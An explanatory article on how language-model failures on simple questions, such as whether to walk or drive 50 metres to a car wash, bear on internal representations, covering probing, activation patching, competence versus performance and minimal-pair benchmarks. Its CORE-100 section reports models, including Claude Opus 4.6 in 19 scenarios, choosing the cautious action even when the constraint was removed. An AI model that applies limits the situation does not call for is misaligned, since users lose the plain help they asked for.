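# What failures on simple tasks reveal about a language model's internal representations

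## What does it mean for a language model to represent something?

Someone wants to wash their car, lives 50 metres from the car wash, and asks a language model whether to walk or drive there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models answer "walk", even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

A large language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose settings, called weights, are learned from very large amounts of text. Given some text, it scores every possible next piece, and it builds a reply by repeating this one piece at a time. Such models can write working computer programs and still fail questions that a child would answer. A model that fails such a question may lack a concept, such as the concept that washing a car requires the car, or it may have the concept but go wrong on the way to the answer.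 Both explanations concern what happens inside the network, and it is hard to choose between them without first deciding what it means for a network to have, or represent, anything.

### From text to answer

The network processes text as tokens, which are chunks ranging from one character to a whole word. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens, an example that *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce the subject to non-specialists.

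Suppose the text is the car wash question. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers. The list that the model holds at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. Each layer updates it in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions (never from later ones), which is how the state at the end of the question can come to reflect both "car wash" and "50 metres". A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then reworks each position on its own. Both components add their output to what is already there:

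state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying these internals, describes the running sum as a channel that all the components share. Each component reads from it and writes to it, so information from an early layer can persist to the last layer.

The answer comes out at one position, the last token of the prompt. Its final hidden state is the only one from which the model can produce the next token, a fact on which *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) rests its tests of yes/no answers. A last step, the unembedding, turns that state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If only "walk" and "drive" are in play, the decision comes down to a single number, the answer margin:

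m = logit("walk") − logit("drive")

A positive margin m favours "walk". The probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive" is e to the power m, so a margin of 2 makes "walk" about seven times as likely. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, so the margin, which is the difference between the two logits, is also a weighted sum of those numbers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write it as m = u · h, where h is the final hidden state and u is the difference between the two answers' weights. Anything the network computes about cars and distances can affect the choice only through that sum. For a longer reply, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again, so its earlier words become input for later ones.

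### Three claims in one word

In machine learning, "representation" often just means a hidden state. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that this meaning is too weak to support the explanations people want to give, such as that a model misjudged a sentence because it mistook a noun for a verb. In explanations like this, "the model represents X" can mean at least three different things.

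Saying that a language model represents X can mean that X is decodable, so an outside observer can recover it from the model's hidden states. It can also mean that X is causally used, so altering the information about X inside the model changes the answer as the new information would predict. Or it can mean that X is available across many tasks, so the model uses the same internal encoding of X for any question that depends on it.

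An invented network shows how these come apart. It answers walk-or-drive questions, and its last hidden state has only two numbers. The number n is 1 when the destination is near and 0 when it is far. The number c is 1 when the car has to be at the destination and 0 when it does not. The network then computes

logit("walk") = 2n

logit("drive") = 1 + w × c

where w is a weight that training has fixed. Suppose w is 0. Anyone who looks at c can tell without error whether the car must come along, so the constraint is decodable. But changing c moves neither logit, and the network answers "walk" for every near destination, by 2 to 1.

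Now suppose w is 3. For the nearby car wash, "walk" still scores 2 and "drive" scores 4. Resetting c to 0 lowers the score for "drive" to 1, so the answer changes to "walk", which is correct if the car no longer has to come. The network therefore causally uses the constraint. Suppose it also advises whether to take car keys on an errand. If it does this from a memorised list of errands, without using c, then resetting c changes the travel advice but not the packing advice. The constraint is available across tasks only if both computations use it.

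Much of the evidence about real models comes from three techniques. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a chosen property. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate hidden state, as if it were the final one, to see which answer scores highest at that depth. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and measures how the answer changes. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of copying a state from the run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into the run on "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". On their own, probes and the logit lens give evidence about what can be decoded from a hidden state. Patching gives evidence about what the model uses, because it changes the state instead of only reading it.

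Real networks show something like the case where w is 0. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a probe on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that predicted with 88% accuracy whether a hidden constraint applied. Copying in a hidden state from a prompt that stated the constraint explicitly barely changed the margin (−0.07). They patched only one layer at one position, so the model may still use the information elsewhere. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related gap for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. The study broke the probe down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites hidden states as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and then switched features off. Choosing features only by how close they were to the probe's direction was a poor way to find the ones that drove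 behaviour. Also taking into account how active each feature was flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the information probes can decode is not always the information a model uses, based on image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions that held the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the prediction. In middle layers, patching the same kind of position flipped predictions, even though probes recovered little about the count there. Those positions may have influenced the prediction by carrying some intermediate signal rather than the count itself.

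A probe can also be too simple to detect a property that the network represents. Suppose the invented network stored its constraint as agreement between two numbers, so that "both 1" or "both 0" meant the car must come. A linear probe, which can only weigh and add, would get at most three of the four combinations right, but a later layer with a nonlinear step could recover the constraint perfectly. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from low probe accuracy that a property is absent.

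Philosophers of cognitive science have drawn similar lines for a long time, and their versions are useful where the three claims are still loose. Harding proposes three criteria. The hidden states must carry information about the property, in the technical sense of mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state h is known. If a probe succeeds on inputs it never saw in training, the difference between the two is not negligible. The system must also use the information, so weakening it while leaving the rest of the state alone should make performance on the task worse. This second condition is hard to meet because the same numbers in h can carry several properties at once.

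Harding's remaining criterion is that a state must be able to misrepresent. In the invented network with w at 3, an oddly phrased question about a car wash might leave c at 0. The network would then answer "walk" because it relied on c and c was wrong. So a wrong answer isn't necessarily evidence against a representation, and sometimes we need a representation to explain the error.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, ties representation to robust behaviour, which can be robust failure, rather than to success. A traveller who lines up the compass rose backwards on a map of Toronto will reliably get lost, but still has a map. The same map carries information about the ink in stock at the factory where it was printed. That information could be decoded from the map, but no one uses it to navigate, so on Yetman's account the map does not represent the ink.

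Neither account requires one representation to serve many tasks, and Harding deliberately defines representation relative to a task. The requirement comes from the word "concept", which Barez and colleagues define as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised across contexts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes a similar requirement, uniformity, under which the same internal representation should work in different domains. Uniformity comes in degrees, and the paper predicts that actual models will fall somewhere in the middle. Whether a model has a concept may therefore have no yes-or-no answer, even when every measurement is clean.

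### Where a correct answer can be lost

The path from text to answer gives a wrong answer several possible origins.

1. The input never carried the information. A question may not mention that the car is at home, and a model that receives "Colosseum" as four chunks does not receive its nine letters, so any knowledge of the spelling has to come from training. Supplying missing facts is a partial test. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, what car the user had and where it was parked. Correct answers to the car wash question rose from 0% to 30% over 20 trials, so missing facts were at most part of the trouble.

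2. Training never formed the concept. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models from the open Pythia family a list that paired six names with six tasks, then some distracting text, then a question about one name. In the two smallest models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, a probe for the right task ended up at or barely above the one-in-six rate of guessing. In models with a billion parameters or more it reached 65 to 71%. The small models show what a missing ability would look like from outside, subject to the warning about weak probes.

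3. The model has the concept, but this question did not trigger it. Jo also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, and 85% of its answers were then correct. Failure to trigger is a natural reading, though this is one model and one question in a small study by a single author, and it looked only at outputs. A computation can also start and give out. Villuri and colleagues had models check where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid, and scored a probe for the right verdict on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.70 on short paths and 0.58 on long ones.

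4. The concept was active, but something outweighed it. Set w to 0.5 in the invented network and the nearby car wash gives "drive" 1.5 against 2 for "walk". The constraint is decodable and it pushes the answer the right way, only not far enough. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the car wash failure in these terms, with the short distance as the stronger influence in most models. A weight of 0 is the limiting case.

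5. The answer reached the logits, but the decision threshold was off. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a minimal example. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1 equally often, let the logit for label 0 always be 0, and let the logit for label 1 be Z − 2. That second logit is −2 or −1, so the model picks label 0 every time, yet anyone who sees the logit knows Z exactly. Villuri and colleagues found a real case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, which had to judge 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid. It answered YES to all of them and so scored 50%. Its margins were still informative: a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a higher margin than an invalid one about 89% of the time. The whole set of margins sat too far on the YES side, by 4.6 standard deviations, and moving the threshold raised accuracy to 81%.

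6. The answer came out in the wrong format. A larger model in the same family, with 8 billion parameters, gave 113 free-form replies out of 1,200 that contained neither YES nor NO. It scored 84.8%, below its 4-billion-parameter sibling at 93.2%. When Villuri and colleagues restricted it to the two words, it scored 94.3%.

Counting wrong answers does not distinguish most of these possibilities. Measurements taken earlier in the model's computation can separate some of them, and Villuri and colleagues propose a comparison for models whose answers are no better than chance. If the margin still ranks the cases correctly, the threshold is wrong. If the margin is at chance but a probe succeeds, the network has computed the verdict but the final weighted sum does not recover it. If both are at chance, a linear probe can find nothing more. This last result is equally consistent with a concept that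 training never formed and one that this particular question did not trigger. To tell those two apart, an experimenter needs a different question that would trigger the concept if the model had it.

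## When is a wrong answer evidence that a concept is missing?

Most people who conclude that a model lacks a concept have only its answers to go on. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare their position to that of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests and then scores at chance on tests from other teachers. The tutor begins to doubt that the student understands arithmetic, and wonders about cheating or memorised questions. Applied to a language model, the reasoning runs:

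1. A model that has the concept should succeed at every type of task for which the concept is enough.
2. The model fails at one such task.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the concept.

Few tasks can be done with a single concept alone. Counting the r's in "strawberry" takes a concept of counting, but also knowledge of the word's spelling and the ability to give the answer in the form the examiner wants. A model can fail because it lacks any of these, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that the concept of counting is missing.

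### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) distinguishes competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who mistakenly says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". Listeners who know all the grammar involved can also fail to understand sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, because their working memory is limited. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge.

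Psychologists test whether a failure comes from a missing concept or from some other obstacle by removing the suspected obstacle. Babies who drop their toys may seem not to understand gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. So researchers showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. The same method can confirm a deficit. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts cannot make the sounds. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

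Firestone argues that researchers should give machines the same treatment but rarely do. One image classifier labelled a pattern of visual noise "crossword puzzle". This may not mean that it sees very differently from people, because it had to choose from a fixed list of labels and people normally don't. When Zhou and Firestone showed people such images with a few labels from the same list, people's choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict.

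Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence without using the word "knowledge", which may seem wrong for a machine. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions, and performance as how close its behaviour comes to that standard in an experiment. They observe that researchers readily use the distinction to discount a model's successes but hardly ever to excuse its failures.

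### How a model can have the concept and still fail

Millière and Rathkopf describe three causes of failure in a competent model, the most familiar of which they call auxiliary task demands. To test whether a model tracks English grammar, a researcher can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask for the number of the better sentence. Or the researcher can skip the question and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. The second method often produces better results, since the first also requires an explicit judgement about language, which is a separate ability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) goes further and proposes that a model's competence, if the word applies at all, lies in these probabilities, while its answers to prompts are its performance.

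Whether a demand counts as auxiliary depends on what the test is for. Webb and colleagues found that models do well at puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver must change another string in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models do worse when the puzzles use a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly. On this account, weak counting is an auxiliary problem in the analogy test, though it may be the deficit being tested for when a model is asked to count letters.

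A model may also answer wrongly because it has too little computation available when it answers. If it must answer immediately, it can use only a fixed number of layers, but writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can instead repeat part of its computation before answering, without writing any extra words. One test sentence describes someone who is putting glow sticks into jars to make lamps and needs larger jars because something is too big. The model favours "jars" as the thing that is too big after a few repetitions, but switches to "glow sticks" after more repetitions on the same question.

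In the remaining case, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic interference, a model learns a sound procedure but another process interferes with it. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic can learn a general method for adding while still keeping memorised answers, which cause errors on new sums until further training removes them. The car wash failure is also mechanistic interference if, as Li, Zhang and colleagues propose, the short distance affects the model's answer more than the need for the car does.

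Questions about letters are also hard because of how the model receives text. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may divide "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which hides the three r's from the model. A person who saw the word as three unfamiliar symbols would be in a similar position. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the failure to a limit of perception rather than of thought. In a fitting analogy, *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* points out that obstructing someone's visual field does not mean that they cannot read.

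The analogy is only partly right, because someone with a blocked view has no way to identify the letters, whereas a model may have learned the spelling in training.

### How much one failure should count

Bayes' rule gives the inference a precise form:

P(lacks | fail) / P(has | fail) = [P(fail | lacks) / P(fail | has)] × [P(lacks) / P(has)]

Here "has" and "lacks" mean that the model has or lacks the concept. The left side is the odds that the concept is missing, given the failure, and the last ratio is the odds before anyone asked the question. The middle ratio is the weight of the failure as evidence, and it is large only when failure is much more likely without the concept than with it. It therefore depends heavily on P(fail | has), how often a model with the concept would fail this question anyway. Awkward instructions, too little computation, interference and tokenization all raise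 this probability.

Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack a concept of counting, and we ask it two letter-counting questions. All the numbers here are invented. The first question uses a long word, which the model receives as a few tokens. A model without the concept fails this question 95% of the time, and a model with it still fails 70% of the time because it cannot recover the spelling. The second question uses a short word with spaces between its letters. A model without the concept fails this one 80% of the time, since it sometimes guesses right, while a model with it fails only 5% of the time.

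| Question | Weight of a failure | Chance the concept is missing after a failure | Chance it is missing after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long word, seen as tokens | 0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.4 | 58% | 14% |
| Short word, letters separated | 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 | 94% | 17% |

The first failure should barely change our belief about whether the model has the concept, but the second should change it a lot. The last column shows that success on the first question is still quite informative, because in this example a model without the concept almost never answers it correctly.

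Collecting more failures of the same type can add much less evidence that a concept is missing than collecting the same number of independent failures. Five failures on long words would bring the chance that the concept is missing to 82% if they were independent, but the same tokenizer produced the input for all five. If it caused the first failure, it will probably cause the other four, whether or not the model can count.

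### Can every failure be excused?

The 70% figure was invented, and an obvious objection is that a model's defenders can always invent one. For any wrong answer, they can propose an obstacle that makes P(fail | has) high enough that the failure is only weak evidence that the competence is missing. If they can always do this, no experiment could refute the claim that the model has the competence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes the same danger in psychology. Without independent evidence, claims about performance limits only protect a theory from its failed predictions, and researchers rarely supply that evidence even for humans.

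If an obstacle causes a failure, removing the obstacle should prevent it. Anyone who blames the tokens should therefore expect the failure to disappear, or nearly so, when the letters arrive separately. In the invented example, someone who raises P(fail | has) to 70% for the first question on these grounds has to set it at something like 5% for the second. If the model fails both, the chance that the concept is missing is 96%. If it fails the first and passes the second, the chance drops to 22%. Both figures assume that the two answers are independent given whether the model has the concept.

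Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, used roughly this method to test whether the demands of a task can explain a model's wrong answers. Extra demands impair the youngest children most, so Hu and Frank predicted that such demands would hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. They gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, more and less demanding versions of four tests. For number analogies and for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the models had to either write an answer or just give the correct option a higher probability than the others. For word prediction and grammar, Hu and Frank either asked the model an explicit question or read its probabilities directly.

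The gap between the two versions generally shrank as models grew, although the Pythia family was an exception. The effect was statistically significant for every test except the trick questions. In OLMo 7B, which has published snapshots from its training, ability appeared earlier on the less demanding versions of the two tests tracked. The prediction could have failed, contrary to the objection that excuses for wrong answers never run that risk. However, it was about groups of models and does not establish which particular wrong answers should be excused. Establishing that requires closely matched questions that differ only in the suspected obstacle or in the one fact that should change the answer.

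Someone who accepts the distinction between competence and performance can still count a failure as evidence that a machine lacks an ability. Firestone gives an example from older networks. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone finds that none of the usual obstacles would explain this gap. The images were simple, people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and limits on human eyesight can hardly explain why humans did better. Firestone concludes that these networks very probably lacked the ability, while granting that a more accommodating test might still reveal it.

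The reply works well for obstacles that an experimenter can name and remove, but less well for interference. If we claim that some other process got in the way but can't say which process or when it operates, the claim doesn't help us predict how the model will answer the next question. We also can't switch that process off from outside the model. Millière and Rathkopf accept that the most direct way to check whether an obstacle caused an error is to look inside the model.

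Help can also supply an ability instead of revealing it. Jo's prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 set out the situation and the task before answering the car wash question. This may have brought out an understanding of the car's role that the model already had, or it may equally have done part of the reasoning for the model. Defining competence by "ideal conditions" does not settle which happened, because almost any model is competent if those conditions include enough hints. To keep competence testable, researchers have to say before the test how much help they will allow.

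### Correct answers are ambiguous too

The invented travel network with w = 0 does not use information about whether the car has to come along. If the car wash is 20 kilometres away, it correctly answers "drive", but only because it answers "drive" for everything far away. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that because very different systems can produce identical answers, good output alone never justifies crediting a machine with a human ability.

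Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for such cases in ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as inside and outside. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Given the grids as text, with numbers for colours, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% at medium reasoning effort, compared with 73.0% for people, who saw pictures. The researchers also asked for the rule in words and judged it by hand. In one puzzle, the right answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to list the rarest colour codes in numerical order and choose the second smallest, which happened to produce the correct grid.

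Overall, even the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did, so accuracy on text overstated the models' grasp of the concepts. Accuracy on pictures understated it. Without extra tools, o3's accuracy at the same effort fell to 5.6%, yet a substantial share of the models' rules still captured the intended idea. A stated rule is also model output and may not describe what happened inside the model, though it matched the grid the model produced in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

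Shortcuts affect the Bayesian calculation by raising the chance that a model without the concept answers correctly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strawberry question and its answer appear so often in training text that a model unable to count gets it right 90% of the time, while one that can count gets it right 95% of the time. A correct answer then barely changes the odds that the model can count.

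### What sceptics get right

Many sceptics take erratic failure as a sign that a model's understanding is shallow. A common response is that people fail erratically too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two" without noticing that the question should say Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son", because the surgeon is his mother. Language models have answered that the surgeon is the mother even when the riddle is changed so that the mother died. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a learned answer too quickly.

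*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that it would be a double standard to dismiss human mistakes as slips while demanding near-perfect scores from models. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the underlying bias "anthropofabulation", the tendency to score other systems against an exaggerated view of human ability.

These points are a good reply to a sceptic who treats one failure as proof that a concept is missing, but a much weaker reply to one who looks at the pattern of failures. If a model has a general concept that is sometimes blocked by an obstacle, it should fail where the obstacle is present. Failures that come and go when a name is changed or a sentence is reordered, with no identifiable obstacle, fit better with a collection of narrow routines that each handle some wordings. We then need more hypotheses than "has the concept" and "lacks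 the concept", because a model might answer most questions correctly and still have nothing that covers them all. Some researchers use the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases where a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it.

Grzankowski and colleagues use the term "specificity problem" for the open question of how irregular a model's failures must be before they count as evidence that it lacks a concept. Almost nobody would conclude this from a single unhumanlike slip, while almost everyone would after a catastrophic run of errors. Actual models fall between these extremes, where the answer depends partly on how demanding a notion of the concept one starts with.

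*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives the sceptics some support, using networks small enough to check against exact answers. The networks predicted rounds of an artificial game in which each round places numbers in five slots. The right prediction depends on whether the total in slot 1 is low, middling or high, and on something about earlier rounds. Average error was tiny, below 0.0003 bits, but on specially built sequences the predicted probabilities were off by up to about 0.25. A linear probe could read the total in slot 1 with 97 to 98% accuracy, and the networks' misreadings clustered near the boundaries between the three categories. The networks had learned the total well enough for ordinary play but not exactly, which is close to what sceptics suspect of language models.

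The same experiments also show that networks can make errors even when they are given the exact totals. When Tsiokos supplied these totals, the networks misread at most 2 of the 24,435 possible boards if each possible total had its own on/off input, but between 10 and 317 if the totals were plain numbers. Both conditions supplied the same information, so the extra errors came from its format. Some failures remained unexplained even with exact totals. This single-author preprint covers only very small networks, and Tsiokos leaves open whether large models fail for the same reasons.

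## How much can carefully paired questions show?

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user posted the car wash question with replies from Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all of which recommended walking. Versions of the question were already circulating. *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026), a Taiwanese news story from two days earlier, describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT recommends walking partly because the car might get dirty on the way.

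In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) tested the question more systematically for Opper, a company whose software gives access to many models. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. In a single run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Over ten further runs, only five chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 chose it seven times out of ten, and 33 models never chose it.

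A survey firm gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Presumably nearly all of them know that washing a car requires the car. If so, people who have the concept still fail this question about 28% of the time, perhaps because they answer in a hurry. By Bayes' rule, one wrong answer then multiplies the odds that a person lacks the concept by at most 1/0.285, or about 3.5. Ten wrong answers out of ten are harder to explain by haste, but like repeated failures on long words, they may share a single cause.

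The models' explanations also make the scores harder to interpret. Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro were among the 11 models that answered correctly in the single run. Their explanation was that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. In the ten further runs, Sonar produced the same argument each time but concluded "walk". Claude Sonnet 4.5's response included the possibility that the car would have to go through an automatic wash, but its answer was still "walk".

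### Why "drive" is an ambiguous answer

A model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car has to be there. Or it may favour driving in any walk-or-drive question, perhaps because driving is usually the safer recommendation. Li and colleagues distinguish these explanations by removing the constraint that the car has to be there. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home. A model that takes the constraint into account should then switch to "walk", while one that just favours driving will still answer "drive".

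Two questions form a minimal pair if they differ in one small fact and that fact reverses the correct answer. Li and colleagues score a model on such pairs with two probabilities:

p_A = probability of "drive" when the constraint applies

p_R = probability of "drive" when the constraint has been removed

In pairs about other subjects, "drive" stands for whichever action the constraint requires. The difference between the two probabilities is the model's selectivity, S, which they also convert to an accuracy scale:

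S = p_A − p_R

balanced score = ½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always answers "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1. Its selectivity is 0 and its balanced score is 0.5, which is what a coin flip would get. A test that asked only the original type of question would give this model 100%. Subtracting the balanced score from p_A shows how large the overstatement is in general:

p_A − balanced score = ½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

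Here p_R is how often the model applies a constraint that is absent, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses one that is present. So the ordinary test overstates the ability of any model that makes the first error more often than the second.

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had p_A = 1.00 and p_R = 0.18 on 100 pairs, so its selectivity was 0.82 and its balanced score was 0.91. The ordinary test would have given it a perfect score, which is 0.09 too high. The formula gives the same error, ½ × (0.18 − 0) = 0.09.

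### One hundred minimal pairs

Carelessly written pairs can also mislead. Li and colleagues first built a 500-prompt benchmark, HOB, that included versions of its questions without the constraint. These differed from the originals by about ten words on average, so a model's answer might have changed for an unrelated reason. For their second benchmark, CORE-100, they changed as little as possible. One pair replaces "couch", which is too heavy to carry, with "lamp", which a person can carry home on foot. The two versions of a question never differ in length by more than two words.

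Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. One hundred scenarios entered the benchmark. In July 2026, the researchers asked ten models each question seven times. The table gives results for seven of the models. Its last column covers only "presence" constraints, where something has to be at the destination, as in the car wash question.

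| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced score | p_A, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
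| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | – |

All ten models applied constraints that were absent more often than they missed ones that were present, so the ordinary test overstated every model's score by 0.04 to 0.11. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on p_A but fourth on the balanced score. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the same cautious action whether or not the constraint applied. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, though the human figure is somewhat too high because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.

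By contrast, the models missed presence constraints, the car wash type, most often. Across all ten models, p_A was 0.73 for these constraints and between 0.92 and 1.00 for each of the other types, such as a tool that can't do the job or a shop that doesn't offer the service. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average. This breakdown was exploratory and covers just 16 presence scenarios, but HOB showed the same pattern in a partly different set of models, with presence constraints the hardest type for 12 of 14.

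Li and colleagues also tried stating the constraint, for instance that the couch was far too heavy to carry. To test whether any added clause would help, they also tried an irrelevant one about the colour of the couch's fabric. The relevant clause raised Llama 4 Scout's rate of correct answers by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant one did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect on any model. These two models can therefore often act on a constraint that they fail to infer. However, the researchers added the clauses only to questions where the constraint applied, so they did not check whether a model would also respond correctly to a clause stating that the lamp was light.

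### The grader can make the same mistake

In CORE-100, the model chooses between two labelled options, so a simple program can read its answer. When the answers are free-form advice, researchers often use another language model as the grader and tell it what each question tests. Li and colleagues checked how this affects the grading of paired questions by having GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew.

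When GPT-5.4 received only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it graded all 480 responses correctly. The researchers then added a description of the constraint, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle", and used the same description for both versions of a pair. GPT-5.4 still graded every answer correctly where the constraint applied, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to questions without the constraint as wrong.

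So the grader over-applied the constraint, as the models it was grading sometimes do. A researcher relying on these grades would conclude that the models almost never adapt when the constraint is removed, even though most of the sampled answers did adapt. Using a single description for both versions would be an easy mistake to make, since both belong to the same scenario.

### Can a better prompt fix the failure?

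In several studies, researchers tried to prevent the failure by changing the instructions given with the question. The most striking improvement came from Jo's four-step prompt, which made Claude Sonnet 4.5 describe the situation and the task before answering. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Jo suggests that writing down the goal makes the constraint part of the text, where it can influence every later word.

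The improvement did not carry over to a product's longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) used the same ten-line prompt with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 100 correct answers out of 100. Jo then put the same four steps inside an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines. The model got 0 of 20 right with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

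Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one reply from a separate manual test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. But this can't be the whole explanation, because none of the replies in the condition that scored 0 of 20 mentioned the constraint at any point, so the model didn't reach it in its later reasoning either. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and to keep most answers under 60 words, and Jo did not test these changes separately.

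Neither of Jo's studies included a question like the gift card one. The successful prompt may have helped the model notice the constraint, or it may just have made "drive" more likely in general. Li and colleagues tested this possibility with other prompts. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, and that gain was small (0.04).

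GPT-5.4's results show how an ordinary test can miss a loss of selectivity. When the model had to list the necessary conditions, its p_A barely changed, although it could still have gained about eight points, and its p_R rose by 0.05, so it became slightly less selective. Yet the same instruction had raised its HOB score from 65.8% to 74.8%, which looked like a clear improvement. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable, reduced selectivity much more. DeepSeek R1's p_A stayed almost the same, but its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 because it now applied constraints that were not there.

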